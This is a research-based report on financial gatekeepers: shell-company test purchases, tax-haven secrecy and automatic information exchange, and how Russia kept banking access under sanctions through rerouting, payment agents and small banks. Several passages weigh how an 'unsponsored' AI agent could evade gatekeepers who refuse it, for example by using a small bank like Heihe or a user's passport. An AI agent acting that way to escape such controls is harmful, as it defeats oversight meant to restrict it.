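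A bank can be insensitive to risk without being lenient. A strict bank that demands a certified passport from everybody ignores differences in risk just as much as a bank that serves anyone. The small differences between profiles are therefore little help in estimating how many banks would accept an anonymous customer, but they do suggest that a bank which is lenient towards ordinary companies will often be lenient towards suspicious ones. The comparison may understate how much banks care about risk, because even the innocuous customer was a foreign shell company asking for an account by email, which a cautious bank might already consider risky.

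About a third of the replies in which banks and intermediaries required identification did not say that it had to be the real owner's. Someone who wanted to stay hidden could send the passport of an employee or a paid stand-in and pass the check without revealing who controlled the money.

### Customers on a sanctions list

Gatekeepers can become more sensitive to risk when public attention rises. For *Testing the Effectiveness of Targeted Financial Sanctions on Russia*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2022) wrote to company-formation firms under the names of six Russian officials, changing only their middle initials. The officials were sanctioned under laws named after Sergei Magnitsky, a Russian lawyer who died in prison in 2009, and a web search for any of the names immediately showed this connection. The researchers did not write to banks because deceiving a bank would have been a crime.

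Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, firms in countries with Magnitsky laws treated sanctioned names about the same as ordinary ones. They made offers without requiring identification in response to 4.2% of emails from sanctioned names and 4.1% of the others, although the first figure represents only ten offers. In May 2022, the shares were 3.3% for sanctioned names and 7.4% for the others. The laws had not changed, and firms in countries without them also became less willing to reply to sanctioned names, though the effect was weaker there. The war and the attention it brought therefore probably explain much of the shift.

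Even with this new caution, a sanctioned person in a country with Magnitsky laws needed only about 30 emails to find an anonymous offer, compared with about 14 for an ordinary customer. Findley and colleagues point out that emails are free and that someone could send enough in a day to find several willing firms.

### From replies to an acceptance rate

These results give different estimates of the probability that a gatekeeper accepts an unwanted customer, depending on how firms that didn't reply are counted. In the first round, 8.7% of all emails led to an offer without identification, compared with 22% of replies. The lower figure is right if every firm that didn't reply was refusing, and the higher one is closer to the truth if those firms were simply not doing business with strangers.

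Most failures to reply seem to have been unrelated to risk. Findley and colleagues sent a harmless follow-up to the company-formation firms that had not replied, asking little more than whether they were still in business, and over 90% ignored that too. About 75% of banks did not answer a similarly harmless email sent before the main study. The main study then got replies to 22.7% of its 15,563 messages. The researchers also telephoned a sample of 95 banks that had not replied, but could not reach most of them.

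But some firms refused by not replying. Outside the American experiment, the terrorism-risk customer got no reply to 58% of his emails, compared with 45% for the ordinary customer. Because the emails were otherwise similar and were sent at random, the customer's profile must account for most or all of the 13-point gap.

The share of all emails is more useful to someone searching for a lenient firm, since an unanswered email still takes a little effort, but the share of replies is better for estimating coverage. Measured by replies, about 78% of active firms refused or asked for some identification, and only about 52% refused or asked for a certified document. A customer who could forge an ordinary passport scan could therefore hope for offers from about 19% of emails in either round, although a firm might still notice the forgery.

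The shell-company figures are based on offers made by email, not completed sales, but firms' requirements seem to stay the same through to the sale. In an earlier study, Sharman followed 45 firms through to the final step and bought companies from three of them. Allred and colleagues report that none of the 45 changed its requirements along the way. They also argue that firms that are easy to find online are probably stricter than those that avoid attention, so the true rate of leniency may be higher. Their estimate that a customer needs only four attempts is less useful here, because they count a firm that asks for an uncertified passport as having asked for nothing.

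Probably 5–10% of cold approaches to company-formation firms led to an offer to form a company without identification. The rate was lower for obviously dangerous customers and much higher among American incorporation services. At a rate of 9%, approaching fifty firms chosen at random would almost guarantee an offer.

No such estimate is possible for banks. Banks replied to 22.7% of approaches, but some of those replies were refusals or requests for proper identification, so fewer than 22.7% of approaches produced an offer. A bank may also discover a problem after its first email, when it examines the documents or interviews the customer. The study is compatible with the 1% acceptance rate used earlier as an illustration, but also with much higher and lower rates.

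The shell-company figures apply most directly to an unsponsored agent with no identity to offer, since a delegated agent could send its user's passport. They also measure compliance with a rule that most governments had already endorsed. A smaller share of gatekeepers would probably enforce a new restriction on agents at first, unless they had stronger reasons to do so.

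## What happened when most tax havens gave up bank secrecy and some did not?

French banks reported their customers' investment income to the French tax office, so a French saver who wanted to hide such income had to take the money abroad. Swiss banks made no such reports, and bank secrecy laws protected their customers' details. Tax evaders could find similarly lenient banks in dozens of havens. In April 2009 the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, pressed tax havens to become stricter by threatening them with economic sanctions.

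The OECD, which led the campaign, listed 42 havens that fell short of its standards. To comply, each had to sign at least 12 treaties promising to exchange tax information with other countries. All of them agreed within five days, and the G20 declared that the era of bank secrecy was over. Johannesen and Zucman (2014), in *The End of Bank Secrecy?*, counted more than 300 treaties signed between the G20 summit and the end of the year.

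That was a small part of the roughly 11,000 treaties needed to link all 52 havens with each of the world's 220 or so countries and territories. Almost a third of the treaties havens signed in 2009 were with other havens, which did not help the countries losing tax. A haven with 12 treaties could also be strict towards customers from one country and still keep secrets for customers from another.

The treaties were few, and they were also weak. A government could request information only about a named taxpayer, and only if it had a well-documented suspicion. The United States made 894 requests from 2006 to 2010 under more than 80 tax treaties, although one Swiss bank had admitted in 2008 to having over 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts.

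### Where the money went

One of France's richest people had two undeclared Swiss accounts, worth $160 million, when France and Switzerland amended their treaty in August 2009. In taped conversations that later became part of the Bettencourt affair, her wealth manager said it was too risky to leave the money in Switzerland or to bring it home. He suggested Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, none of which had agreed to exchange information with France. (The money did return to France, but only after the tapes became public.)

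To find out whether other evaders thought the same way, Johannesen and Zucman obtained confidential figures from the Bank for International Settlements, which collects statistics from banks around the world. The figures covered the deposits that residents of each country held in each of 13 havens, every quarter from the end of 2003 to mid-2011. Johannesen and Zucman could therefore compare how French deposits in Switzerland changed after the treaty with how deposits unaffected by any treaty changed.

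A treaty reduced deposits by about 11%. Deposits between banks, which have nothing to do with personal tax evasion, did not change, so a general decline in the havens that signed probably does not explain the drop. Evaders also seem to have responded to publicity, since new treaties led to withdrawals but changes in a haven's own law with the same legal effect did not.

Most of the money that left seems to have gone to other havens, as the weakest-link objection predicts. Total haven deposits stayed at around $2.7 trillion from 2007 to 2011. Guernsey signed 19 treaties that met the OECD's standard and lost 15% of its deposits, while Cyprus signed two and gained 60%. When a country signed a treaty with one haven, its residents' deposits grew by about 1.2% in each haven that still had no treaty with it, but did not grow in havens that had one. This growth was mostly in havens that had also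 stayed out of an earlier European scheme for taxing savings.

Johannesen and Zucman were unsure why the effect was so modest. Companies owned some of the deposits and had no reason to react. If tax evaders owned about half of the deposits, as the evidence suggested, their holdings fell by about 22%, so most of the hidden money stayed where it was. Evaders may have correctly judged that a treaty was unlikely to expose them.

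The figures may also have left out part of the response. Almost a quarter of haven deposits belonged on paper to residents of other havens, largely because evaders used shell companies. If a French evader held a Swiss account through a Panamanian company, the statistics recorded the money as Panama's. Under plausible assumptions about who owned these companies, a treaty may have cut such deposits by as much as 45%.

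A third possibility was that some evaders had kept their money offshore but begun to declare it. This can be partly checked with Swiss data, because Swiss banks withheld tax on the interest of European Union residents unless the customer chose to declare it at home. Declared interest remained at roughly 10–20% of the total, and it rose no faster among residents of countries that had signed a treaty with Switzerland than among residents of those that had not. Johannesen and Zucman could not rule out that customers of banks in other havens had begun to declare more.

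### Why the last haven is the hardest to close

When a tax haven gives up bank secrecy, customers move to the havens that keep it. *Fighting Multiple Tax Havens* (Elsayyad and Konrad, 2010) models how this changes what a government must pay to win over the remaining havens. In the model, one government can pay either of two havens to "close", which means sharing information fully, so that the haven is no longer useful to evaders.

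Some savers' money never leaves home, some will go only to one haven, perhaps because of language or distance, and the rest goes wherever it is cheapest. Suppose $60 billion stays at home, each haven has $10 billion that will go only there, and $20 billion is mobile. The government taxes capital at 2% a year, and each haven then sets a fee for hiding it.

While both havens are open, each could earn $200 million a year by charging its loyal customers the full 2%. Either haven could lower its fee to attract the mobile money, but the other would then have a reason to charge slightly less. This competition eliminates any gain from the mobile money, so each haven still earns $200 million a year on average.

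If one haven closes, the other has no competitor and can charge 2% on both its own $10 billion and the $20 billion of mobile money. Its earnings triple to $600 million.

A government that negotiates with one haven at a time can therefore close the first for $200 million a year, but the second will want $600 million, for a total of $800 million. If the government instead makes a joint offer that lapses unless both accept, neither haven can hope to be the only one left, so each will accept $200 million and the total is $400 million. If no money is loyal, two open havens compete their fees down to zero, so a joint offer costs almost nothing, while a haven left alone still has to be paid for all the mobile money it could attract.

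In this model, making the havens separate offers always costs the government more than it gains from closing both. Closing only one is worse for the country than closing neither, because savers then pay much higher fees to the remaining haven. That result depends on counting evaders' fees as a national loss, and a tax inspector might not count them that way.

Elsayyad and Konrad conclude that early successes make the campaign against tax havens look easier than it is. If havens have to be closed one at a time, they recommend starting with the strongest, but most treaties at the time were with smaller ones. A later paper that Konrad co-wrote finds that, under plausible conditions, worldwide coordination is least likely when countries negotiate in turn and the most unpredictable one goes last.

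Real governments relied on threats more than payments. Elsayyad and Konrad used payments to keep the model simple, but a threat, like a payment, has to outweigh what the haven would lose by giving in, and the last haven would lose the most. The growth of deposits in Cyprus fits their account of who gains customers, but it doesn't show whether the remaining havens raised their fees.

### Automatic reports

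In September 2013 the G20 endorsed a much more demanding system, which the OECD set out the following year as the Common Reporting Standard. Banks and other financial institutions must identify accounts that belong to foreign residents. Every year, even if nobody suspects the owner of wrongdoing, they report the balances, interest, dividends and sale proceeds to their own tax authority, which passes the information to the owner's home country.

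The United States had already passed its own version, the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), in 2010. It requires foreign banks to report their American customers or face a withholding tax, and almost all have complied.

The campaign for the Common Reporting Standard was much closer to the joint approach that Elsayyad and Konrad preferred. According to the *Peer Review of the Automatic Exchange of Financial Account Information 2025 Update* (2025), the OECD's Global Forum sought to have all its members start exchanging account information on common timelines, except developing countries without a financial centre. The first exchanges took place in 2017, and Switzerland and most others joined in 2018. By 2025 there were 125 participants, according to Parrinello's *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency?* (2026), a review for the EU Tax Observatory, a research institute. The participants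 included every large offshore centre except the United States.

Early results looked much like those of 2009. *Cross border tax evasion after the common reporting standard* (Casi, Spengel and Stage, 2020) compared deposits in havens and other countries from 2014 to 2017 and found that the standard had reduced haven deposits by 11.5%. But when evaders leave money in the same account, deposit totals don't show whether they have started paying tax on it.

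### What happened to hidden wealth

In *Taxing Capital in a Globalized World*, Boas, Johannesen and colleagues (2026) matched about 650,000 reports a year from foreign banks with the income, wealth and bank transfers of the whole Danish population. They estimate that the automatic exchange of such reports made the offshore tax gap, the tax lost because of wealth hidden abroad, about 70% smaller than it would otherwise have been.

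The largest part of this was money that Danes brought home, which made up about 40% of the wealth that would otherwise have stayed hidden. Boas and colleagues estimated this by comparing transfers people received from their own haven accounts with transfers from other people's haven accounts, such as wages and fees. The two moved together from 2005 to 2012. After the announcement in 2013, transfers from people's own accounts rose by 150% relative to the others. The recipients' reported wealth rose by the same amount as the transfers, which suggests that the money had been hidden before.

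Taxpayers began to declare another 20% of the wealth while leaving it abroad. A further 10% remained undeclared, but the tax authority could now see it and recover the tax through audits. Boas and colleagues estimated the 10% with an experiment in which the authority audited randomly chosen taxpayers who had declared much less than the banks reported.

About 30% was still hidden. Some of it was probably in banks that did not follow the rules. Boas and colleagues looked at Danes who had moved money to or from their own foreign accounts and found that in close to 30% of cases, Denmark had received no report.

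Alstadsæter, Johannesen and colleagues (2026), in *Global Financial Transparency and Offshore Wealth Accumulation*, studied money leaving Norway, because a policy can empty old accounts without stopping people from opening new ones. Before 2013, a household that rose from the middle of the wealth distribution to the top 0.1% became about 30 times as likely to send a large sum to a tax haven in a given year. From 2013, it became only about three times as likely. Households that sent large sums in the earlier period paid about 7% less tax afterwards, while the tax bills of those that did so in the later period hardly changed. Rich Norwegians set up more holding companies than before, but they did not use them to send more money to havens.

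The Norwegian study can't show whether money moved to places outside its list of havens. Both that list and the comparison group of ordinary countries leave out the United States and Britain, so money that a Norwegian sent to a New York bank or spent on a London flat would not appear in either. The Danish finding is less affected by this problem, because most of the improvement came from money that researchers could see arriving in Denmark or declared on Danish tax returns.

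Results from other countries are encouraging but uneven. *Global Transparency and Tax Enforcement on Foreign Capital* (Davoine, Le Guern Herry and colleagues, 2026) reports that declared foreign accounts and income rose markedly in France after the G20 endorsed automatic exchange. The Oxford University Centre for Business Taxation's *Does automatic information exchange work in developing countries?* describes many taxpayers who still did not comply, presumably because the authorities did not systematically compare tax returns with the banks' reports. Tax Justice Network's *Did we really end offshore tax evasion* (2024) questions whether the Danish result would hold for every country. Boas and colleagues themselves limit their conclusion to countries with well-funded tax authorities.

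Havens' own enforcement also mattered. Parrinello cites research in which strict enforcement by a haven increased the return of money by up to 73%, while weak enforcement produced no response. A haven gains no tax revenue by policing its banks for another country. In an OECD assessment that Boas and colleagues cite, 36% of 101 jurisdictions complied only partly or not at all.

### The largest country outside the standard

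The United States receives information from foreign banks under FATCA but gives much less in return. Some countries have no agreement that entitles them to any information. Even where an agreement exists, American banks don't have to identify or report the people behind a company that holds an account. Test purchases showed that anonymous American companies are easy to buy. Someone who buys one can open an account in its name, and their home government will probably never learn about it.

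Casi and colleagues found that the United States became an attractive location for foreign deposits after the standard came in. *Offshore Wealth and Uneven Transparency* (Godar and Vergara, 2026) supports this finding with later figures, which show that Switzerland's share of offshore wealth has declined since 2006 while the shares held in the United States, Britain and the Asian financial centres have grown. Part of that shift could reflect where new fortunes came from, since the share of the world's offshore wealth that came from China increased more than elevenfold between 2001 and 2023.

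The American gap matters far more to some regions than others. Latin Americans hold 44% of their offshore wealth in the United States, while residents of Europe and Central Asia hold only 13% of theirs there. Automatic exchange nominally covers 76% of Latin Americans' offshore wealth, but Godar and Vergara calculate that this share falls to 44% if American accounts remain largely secret.

Many poorer countries have a different problem. A country can receive reports under the standard only if it can also collect, protect and send them, and some tax authorities can't. The same Swiss bank may then report its Danish customers and keep quiet about customers from a country outside the system. Godar and Vergara estimate how much offshore wealth no form of automatic exchange reaches:

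| Where the owners live | Share of their offshore wealth outside automatic exchange |
|---|---|
| North America, Europe and Central Asia | Close to 0% |
| South Asia | 12% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 24% |
| East Asia and the Pacific | 26% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 37% |
| Middle East and North Africa | 48% |

### Ways around a rule that almost everyone has adopted

Once most banks in most havens had to report, evaders could look for an asset or a type of customer that the rules left out, and real estate was the obvious choice. Parrinello reports that about 9% of the money that left havens between 2013 and 2016, or some $45 billion, went into British property. Cryptocurrency was also outside the standard. By January 2026, 76 countries had committed to exchanging information on crypto-assets and 26 on real estate, with the first exchanges due in 2028.

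People can also avoid being identified by holding accounts through companies. A bank must look for the owners of a "passive" company, which mainly holds investments, but not those of an "active" company, which does ordinary business. The customer declares which kind it is and the bank is supposed to check, but it may be reluctant to challenge a customer it wants to keep. Authorities in Denmark and Britain could match only 60% of the passive companies in banks' reports to their true owners. For accounts that individuals held directly, match rates were 82–96% in the countries that supplied figures.

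The duty to report can also fall to a more lenient firm. *When Bankers Become Informants* (Bomare and Collin, 2025) analyses leaked data from a bank in the Isle of Man. The rules made someone other than the bank, typically a small fund or trust company, responsible for reporting 81% of the wealth belonging to residents of participating countries. Parrinello points out that clients control some of these firms and so report on themselves. Clients at greater risk of exposure also tended to close their accounts before reporting began.

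Some evaders changed their apparent nationality instead. Several countries sell citizenship, sometimes for as little as $100,000. If a customer shows a bank the new passport, the bank may send its report to the wrong government. Haven deposits from countries with such schemes grew by about 50% after the schemes began.

### How much coverage was enough

The standard covered nearly all havens, with one very large exception, but Parrinello reports that the wealth they disclose is about 40% below independent estimates of what they hold. Boas, Collin and colleagues, in *Did Automatic Exchange of Information End Bank Secrecy?*, put coverage at between 38% and 93% for the countries with the most detailed data, and found that the quality of the reports had improved substantially. Some of the shortfall may come from errors in the estimates of offshore wealth, which researchers infer from gaps in international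 statistics.

Hidden Danish wealth fell by more than two-thirds, although a simple weakest-link model would predict little benefit while some havens stayed out. The comparison with 2009 suggests that wider coverage was part of the reason, because the earlier treaties left so many havens open that moving money to one was easy. But the rule became much stronger at the same time, as automatic reports replaced occasional requests, and no study separates the two effects.

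It also helped that the remaining gaps were awkward to use. A Dane with an American account in their own name could still expect Denmark to receive a report of the income. Hiding the income meant setting up a company, buying property or finding a bank that broke the rules, all of which cost money and risked later exposure. Tax evaders could also declare the money, pay the tax and keep the rest, an alternative that many customers refused by gatekeepers lack.

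## How do sanctioned countries keep finding banks that will serve them?

A country under sanctions still needs imports and a way to pay for them. When some governments forbid their own firms to deal with it, firms elsewhere face less competition for its business and can charge more. In *Busted Sanctions*, the political scientist Bryan Early argues that profit is the main reason other countries trade with the target. They can also send it aid, but aid costs money, so governments tend to give it only when they have a political interest in seeing the sanctions fail. One of his cases is the United Arab Emirates, which profited from trade that undermined American sanctions on Iran.

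*Why Sanctions Busting Leads to Broken Sanctions Policies* (Early, 2014) argues that sanctions rarely succeed when the target gets a lot of this kind of help. The argument also complicates the arithmetic of refusals, which treats each gatekeeper's acceptance rate as fixed. If leniency is a business decision, each refusal makes the customer more valuable to the remaining gatekeepers, as with the last open tax haven in Elsayyad and Konrad's model.

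### Rerouted goods

The sanctions on Russia after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 are among the most extensive ever imposed, and Russia's detailed customs records make it possible to measure their effects. For *Trade Sanctions*, Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025) compiled by hand a list of the export bans that 35 countries imposed. The bans covered 36% of Russia's pre-war imports by value. Each ban applied to a product from a particular country, such as German ball bearings, so the researchers could compare banned imports with those that remained legal.

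Russia's banned imports fell by 55% relative to its legal ones after the invasion, and the drop had reached nearly 72% by December 2023. But its imports of the same products from friendlier countries, such as China and Turkey, rose by nearly 150%. Russian customs forms record both where a shipment came from and where the goods were made. They show that about two-thirds of the increase was goods made in the sanctioning countries and resold through an intermediary. Russia bought far fewer substitutes made in the friendlier countries.

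Across all routes combined, imports of sanctioned products fell by 27%, so rerouting made up for about half of the loss. Russian firms that had relied on the banned goods lost 14% of their revenue compared with other firms, and those in science and technology lost about 20%.

Estimates based on other countries' export figures vary more. *The Eurasian Roundabout*, by Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov of the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD), found that Western goods were reaching Russia through Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. It also found that some goods sent across Russia to a neighbouring country never arrived. The EBRD described this trade as limited in scale in Usov's *EBRD analyses trade flows between Russia, Caucasus and Central Asia*, but Brookings' *Transshipments from the EU to Russia* estimated that rerouting offset at least half of the drop. The customs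 study is probably the best guide, since its data showed where each shipment was made.

### Refusals by Western banks

Buyers still have to pay for rerouted goods, and sanctions on banks affected trade that export bans had missed. Jiao and Wei, in *Financial Sanctions and Russian Trade*, found that export bans did not reduce Russia's trade with non-Western countries and even diverted trade to China and India. Financial sanctions reduced Russia's trade with both Western and non-Western countries, though generally by less outside the West.

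The EU removed seven Russian banks from the SWIFT messaging system in March 2022 and three more in June, including Sberbank, the largest. Jiao and Wei estimate that the first removal cut Russian imports from the EU and the United States by 24.2%, and the second by a further 36.7%. Chinese exports to Russia fell by only 4.59% after the first removal. Much of the drop in trade came from firms that stopped trading altogether, and the number of Russian firms importing goods fell by 13.3% after the second removal.

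The departure of Western banks from Russia had the largest effect, a 48.8% drop in imports from the West, although most of their governments had not told them to leave. Many Russian firms had worked with no other bank, and finding a new one took time and money, so they did not move to the next willing gatekeeper as smoothly as the weakest-link objection might suggest. But trade with non-Western countries partly recovered as Russian firms made more use of other currencies, especially the Chinese renminbi.

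### The American order of December 2023

Secondary sanctions put pressure on banks in countries such as China and Turkey, where local law usually allowed them to serve Russian firms. President Biden authorized such sanctions in Executive Order 14114, signed on 22 December 2023. The law firm Debevoise's *Executive Order Creates New Secondary Sanctions Risks for Non-U.S. Financial Institutions* (2024) explains that the order targeted conduct wholly outside the United States, including indirect support for Russia's military industry.

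An offending bank could have its property frozen or lose the correspondent accounts in the United States through which it makes dollar payments, according to National Law Review's *New Russia Sanctions Intensify Pressure on Banks Worldwide* (2023). It could face penalties even if it had acted "unknowingly", according to Akin Gump's *New Executive Order Authorizes the Imposition of Secondary Sanctions* (2024). That gave banks a reason to turn away customers they could not easily check.

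At first the order covered only dealings with about 1,200 named companies and people, and foreign banks could still serve other Russians, as the financial blogger Koning (2024) noted. But banks became much more cautious in general. Several Chinese banks stopped taking yuan payments from Russia in March 2024, and more followed over the summer, according to CEPA's *The Slow Strangulation of Russia Sanctions*. Payments between Russia and Turkey or Central Asia also fell significantly. Chinese suppliers that had accepted payment from Kyrgyzstan without question for goods going to Russia began to demand export declarations.

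By July, Chinese banks were returning about 80% of yuan transfers from Russian buyers, according to a report in the business daily *Kommersant* cited in Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Some 80% of Russian payments to China returned amid increasing Western pressure* (2024). Banks sometimes held a payment for weeks before rejecting it without explanation, and the customer lost money on fees and exchange rates. Some Chinese suppliers waited six months to be paid.

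These payments were in yuan. Avoiding the dollar did not solve the problem, because American officials were threatening the bank's whole dollar business, whatever currency a Russian customer used.

Trade figures moved in the same direction, though less sharply. Koning reports that Turkish exports to Russia were falling, and that Russian imports from some countries were down by a third since the start of 2024. Total trade between Russia and China still grew by 1.6% in the first half of that year, to $137 billion, according to The Moscow Times' *Delays and Rising Costs Hamper Russia-China Trade in August* (2024). Its sources said Chinese state banks were halting payments "en masse", and that small businesses and sellers of consumer goods suffered most. Russian exporters of oil and grain, which both governments wanted to keep trading, reported no trouble getting paid.

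### Banks with little to lose

Whether the threat works depends on what a bank earns from each side. Suppose a bank would make g dollars a year by serving Russian customers, its dollar business brings in D dollars a year, and it puts the chance of losing that business at c. It does better to refuse if:

c × D > g

As an illustration, a large bank might be able to earn $2 million from Russian customers while making $500 million from its dollar business. It should refuse those customers if it thinks serving them carries more than a 0.4% chance of losing the dollar business. A rural bank that could earn the same $2 million but makes only $1 million from dollar business gains by accepting them even if it is certain to be cut off. Secondary sanctions therefore tend to make large international banks strict and leave the business to small local ones.

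European companies left Iran after the United States withdrew from the 2015 nuclear agreement and restored its sanctions, even though the EU still supported the agreement. They could not risk losing access to the dollar, as the Kyiv School of Economics, KSE (2025), explains. In 2019 the EU set up a payment channel called INSTEX to keep legitimate trade with Iran going, but it did not succeed. China's Bank of Kunlun kept handling Iranian payments after the US Treasury cut it off from the American financial system in 2012. The bank did little business in dollars, and the Treasury had few further penalties to threaten it with.

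VTB, Russia's second-largest bank, was also under American sanctions already. The chairman of the Russian-Asian Business Council described it as the only bank with a Chinese branch that could still settle payments as usual, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s exporters, eager for Russia foothold, tread lightly*.

Banks fear being cut off from the dollar far more than they fear fines, but the threat also has to be credible. Deccan Herald's *Why haven't sanctions stopped Russia?* describes a drop in American sanctions enforcement, which a Treasury spokesperson blamed on the Biden administration. In the formula, weaker enforcement lowers c, so a bank that used to refuse Russian customers may start accepting them even though D has not changed.

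### Small banks and payment agents

Many small and medium-sized Russian businesses moved to Heihe Rural Commercial Bank, a small lender in a Chinese city near the Russian border. It became one of the last Chinese banks willing to process payments from unsanctioned Russian banks, according to *Key Chinese bank reportedly halts Russia payments after EU sanctions* (Zadorozhnyy, 2025).

Other importers turned to payment agents, companies that get money to a foreign supplier for a commission. These are often import-export or logistics companies with offices in both Russia and the supplier's country. Some offset debts against one another, so no money has to cross the Russian border. Payment agents handled under 20% of Russia's cross-border payments at the start of summer 2024 and up to 80% later that year, according to figures from the newspaper *Vedomosti* cited in Russia Matters' *The Rise of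 Russia's Foreign Trade Middlemen*. Even if 80% is too high, thousands of firms evidently found a new payment channel within months.

The agents typically added 3–6% to an invoice, according to the same business-council chairman. Their customers also faced new risks. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes a currency market that developed outside Russia, with exchange rates that could differ significantly from Russia's domestic rates. Tax authorities could also mistake money passing through an account for income, because they saw only one part of the transaction.

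Some payments took other routes. Indian buyers of Russian resources paid Emirati dirhams into intermediary accounts in Dubai, and the money then went on to Russia, according to Re:Russia. Re:Russia also reports that Russian companies used cryptocurrency, mainly to import sensitive goods. A7, a Russia-linked company, built a cross-border payment network with its own rouble-pegged stablecoin, according to Reuters' *What's in the EU's 21st package of sanctions against Russia* (2026).

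None of this restored normal banking. In September 2025 an executive at the Russian metals producer Nornickel said Chinese banks were still delaying payments by up to four weeks, though the problems had peaked in 2024 (Reuters, *Russian Exporters Suffer Continuing Chinese Payment Delays*, 2025). Most trade between China and Russia no longer used the dollar by then, but Ma's *Do China-Russia trade payment frictions show limits of de-dollarisation?* still found bottlenecks as Chinese banks tightened their checks.

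### The EU starts listing foreign banks

EU sanctions bind only people and firms under EU jurisdiction. But the EU can list a foreign bank and forbid European firms to deal with it, which threatens the bank's European business much as an American order threatens its dollar business. In July 2025 the EU listed Chinese banks for the first time, Bermingham reported in *European Union sanctions 2 Chinese banks over aid to Russia*. They were Heihe and another small lender near the border, Suifenhe Rural Commercial Bank.

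By 1 September Heihe had stopped accepting payments from Russia, according to Zadorozhnyy, who cites *Vedomosti*. One listing had apparently closed a channel that many firms relied on, even though the bank was small and local. China retaliated with measures against two EU banks. It lifted them on 24 April 2026, a day after the EU removed two Chinese institutions from its list, according to Xinhua's *China lifts countermeasures against two EU financial institutions* (2026).

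The EU was still finding new banks to list in April 2026, when it added four in Kyrgyzstan, Laos and Azerbaijan. It also removed five foreign institutions that had promised to stop the activity they were listed for, according to the European Commission's *EU adopts 20th package of sanctions against Russia* (2026). The Commission says in its *Questions and Answers on the 20th package of sanctions against Russia* that talks with other governments made some planned listings unnecessary. It has an interest in describing its diplomacy as successful, but the removals suggest that a listed bank may give up Russian business to get its European business back. The Commission also acknowledges in the same document that some foreign banks see Russia's difficulties as "a business opportunity".

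In July the EU added a Mongolian bank, another Kyrgyz bank and two Indian branches of Russian banks to its sanctions list and removed an Azerbaijani bank, according to the Commission's *Questions and answers on the 21st package of sanctions against Russia*. The spread of listings from China to Laos and Mongolia looks like a sign that sanctions are pushing business to new countries, although the EU may also find it easier to list a small bank in a small country than a large Chinese one.

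The EU also restricted alternatives to banks. In April it banned dealings with certain payment agents, which the Commission called the most widespread way around restrictions on cross-border payments. In July it banned dealings with 14 more cryptocurrency platforms and gave itself the power to ban all crypto services in a country that persistently lets Russia use them. It has not yet used that power.

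Similarly, a Russian company whose bank was under sanctions could move to one that was not. In June 2026 the EU was preparing to raise the number of listed Russian banks to over 100. Public Radio of Armenia described this as more than half of the country's 213 internationally connected lenders, which left many others a company could try. On 16 November the EU listed nearly 50 more banks and financial institutions, according to Xinhua's *EU adds 113 individuals, entities to Russia sanctions list* (2026), and the EU's diplomatic service said that sanctions now covered nearly all major Russian banks.

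A week later, the Commission proposed a 22nd round of sanctions that would remove about 60 Russian banks from SWIFT, tighten restrictions on payment networks and target countries that help Russia evade sanctions (Xinhua, *European Commission proposes 22nd round of sanctions against Russia*, 2026). After nearly five years, the EU was still closing routes that earlier rounds had left open.

### Denial, higher prices and smaller scale

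Refused customers may lose access completely, pay more for it, or get less of what they want. Each of these happened to some Russians, and the averages can hide who suffered which outcome.

Complete denial mostly affected particular banks and smaller firms. *The Effects of Economic Sanctions on Russia* (Simola, 2026) reviews research which found that international payments became nearly impossible or very costly for sanctioned banks. Jiao and Wei found that some importers stopped trading altogether. Russia as a whole kept access to foreign banking and to most sanctioned goods.

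Higher prices were much more common. Some suppliers' markups were much larger than the agents' 3–6% commission. Korhonen and Simola (2025), in *From sanctions to price surges*, found that sanctioned goods had become more expensive, often drastically, even when they came from countries that had imposed no sanctions. Turkish exporters charged Russians 25–55% more for sanctioned goods than they charged other customers, according to The Moscow Times's report on the study (2025). A source close to the Russian government complained that China's behaviour was sometimes "outright robbery".

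Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026), in *Russia Pays China a Growing Premium for War-Critical Technology*, calculate that by 2025 Russia was paying Chinese suppliers about four times the normal price (a 300% premium) for the war-critical goods that sanctioning countries most want to keep from it. The premium was considerably lower across all suppliers combined. Part of such price gaps might reflect differences in quality, since a single customs category can include both cheap and expensive versions of a product, and the Kyiv institute that published the figures makes no claim about their cause. CEPII (2025), a French research centre, found a much smaller price rise of 12% across all Russian imports.

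High prices can make access look better than it is. Between 2021 and 2024, the value of Chinese ball bearings sold to Russia rose by 76%, but the quantity fell by 13% (Fortune, 2025), so Russia was paying about twice as much per bearing. Looking only at the value of trade would have made the sanctions look like a failure. The 27% fall in sanctioned imports that Egorov and colleagues found is the broadest measure of this loss of scale, although their data end in 2023, before the American order had any effect.

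Success can mean different things, so these results are compatible with Early's finding that sanctions with many busters rarely succeed. Sanctions have made Russia's supplies scarcer and more expensive, but have not made it end the war. Gatekeepers who refuse AI agents would be trying to achieve something closer to the effect on supplies.

Russia also had help that an AI agent may lack. Its central bank relaxed its position on cryptocurrency, and its banks have their own messaging network as an alternative to SWIFT. China wanted Russian oil and grain, so payments for them continued, and it retaliated when the EU put Chinese banks on its sanctions list. An unsponsored agent has no government to negotiate for it, and a bank that loses access to dollars for serving one could expect little sympathy at home.

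Russia, however, has to pay for a whole economy's imports, which is far more than a few rural banks can handle. An agent that needs one account to rent servers could use a bank as small as Heihe, and a 6% commission would add only $600 to a $10,000 bill.

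## How does one weak bank give its customers access to the world's banking system?

A small bank with no branches abroad can still send money to almost any country through its accounts at correspondent banks, known as correspondent accounts. Suppose a trading company that banks with a small Estonian lender owes $100,000 to a supplier in Ohio:

1. The company tells its bank to pay, and the bank takes $100,000 from the company's account.
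2. The bank sends a payment instruction to its correspondent in New York, where it keeps dollars of its own.
3. The correspondent takes $100,000 from the Estonian bank's account and sends it to the supplier's bank through an American payment system.
4. The supplier's bank adds the money to the supplier's account.

The New York bank's customer is the Estonian bank, and the New York bank has probably never dealt with the trading company. It can compare the names and amount in the payment instruction with sanctions lists and earlier payments, but it can't tell from a name who owns a company or whether the company really sells anything. It relies on the Estonian bank to have found that out when opening the account.

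A correspondent can question the small bank about its procedures, visit its offices and ask about particular payments. But most of the answers come from the small bank itself, which wants to keep the account.

A small bank with no account in New York can hold dollars at a second foreign bank that has one, and the second bank passes on the small bank's payments. This is called a nested account. The New York bank has to trust the second bank to have checked the small bank, and the small bank to have checked the trading company. If an American bank holds accounts for 100 foreign banks, and each of those serves 20 others, it can receive payments from 2,100 banks while having a direct relationship with only 100 of them.

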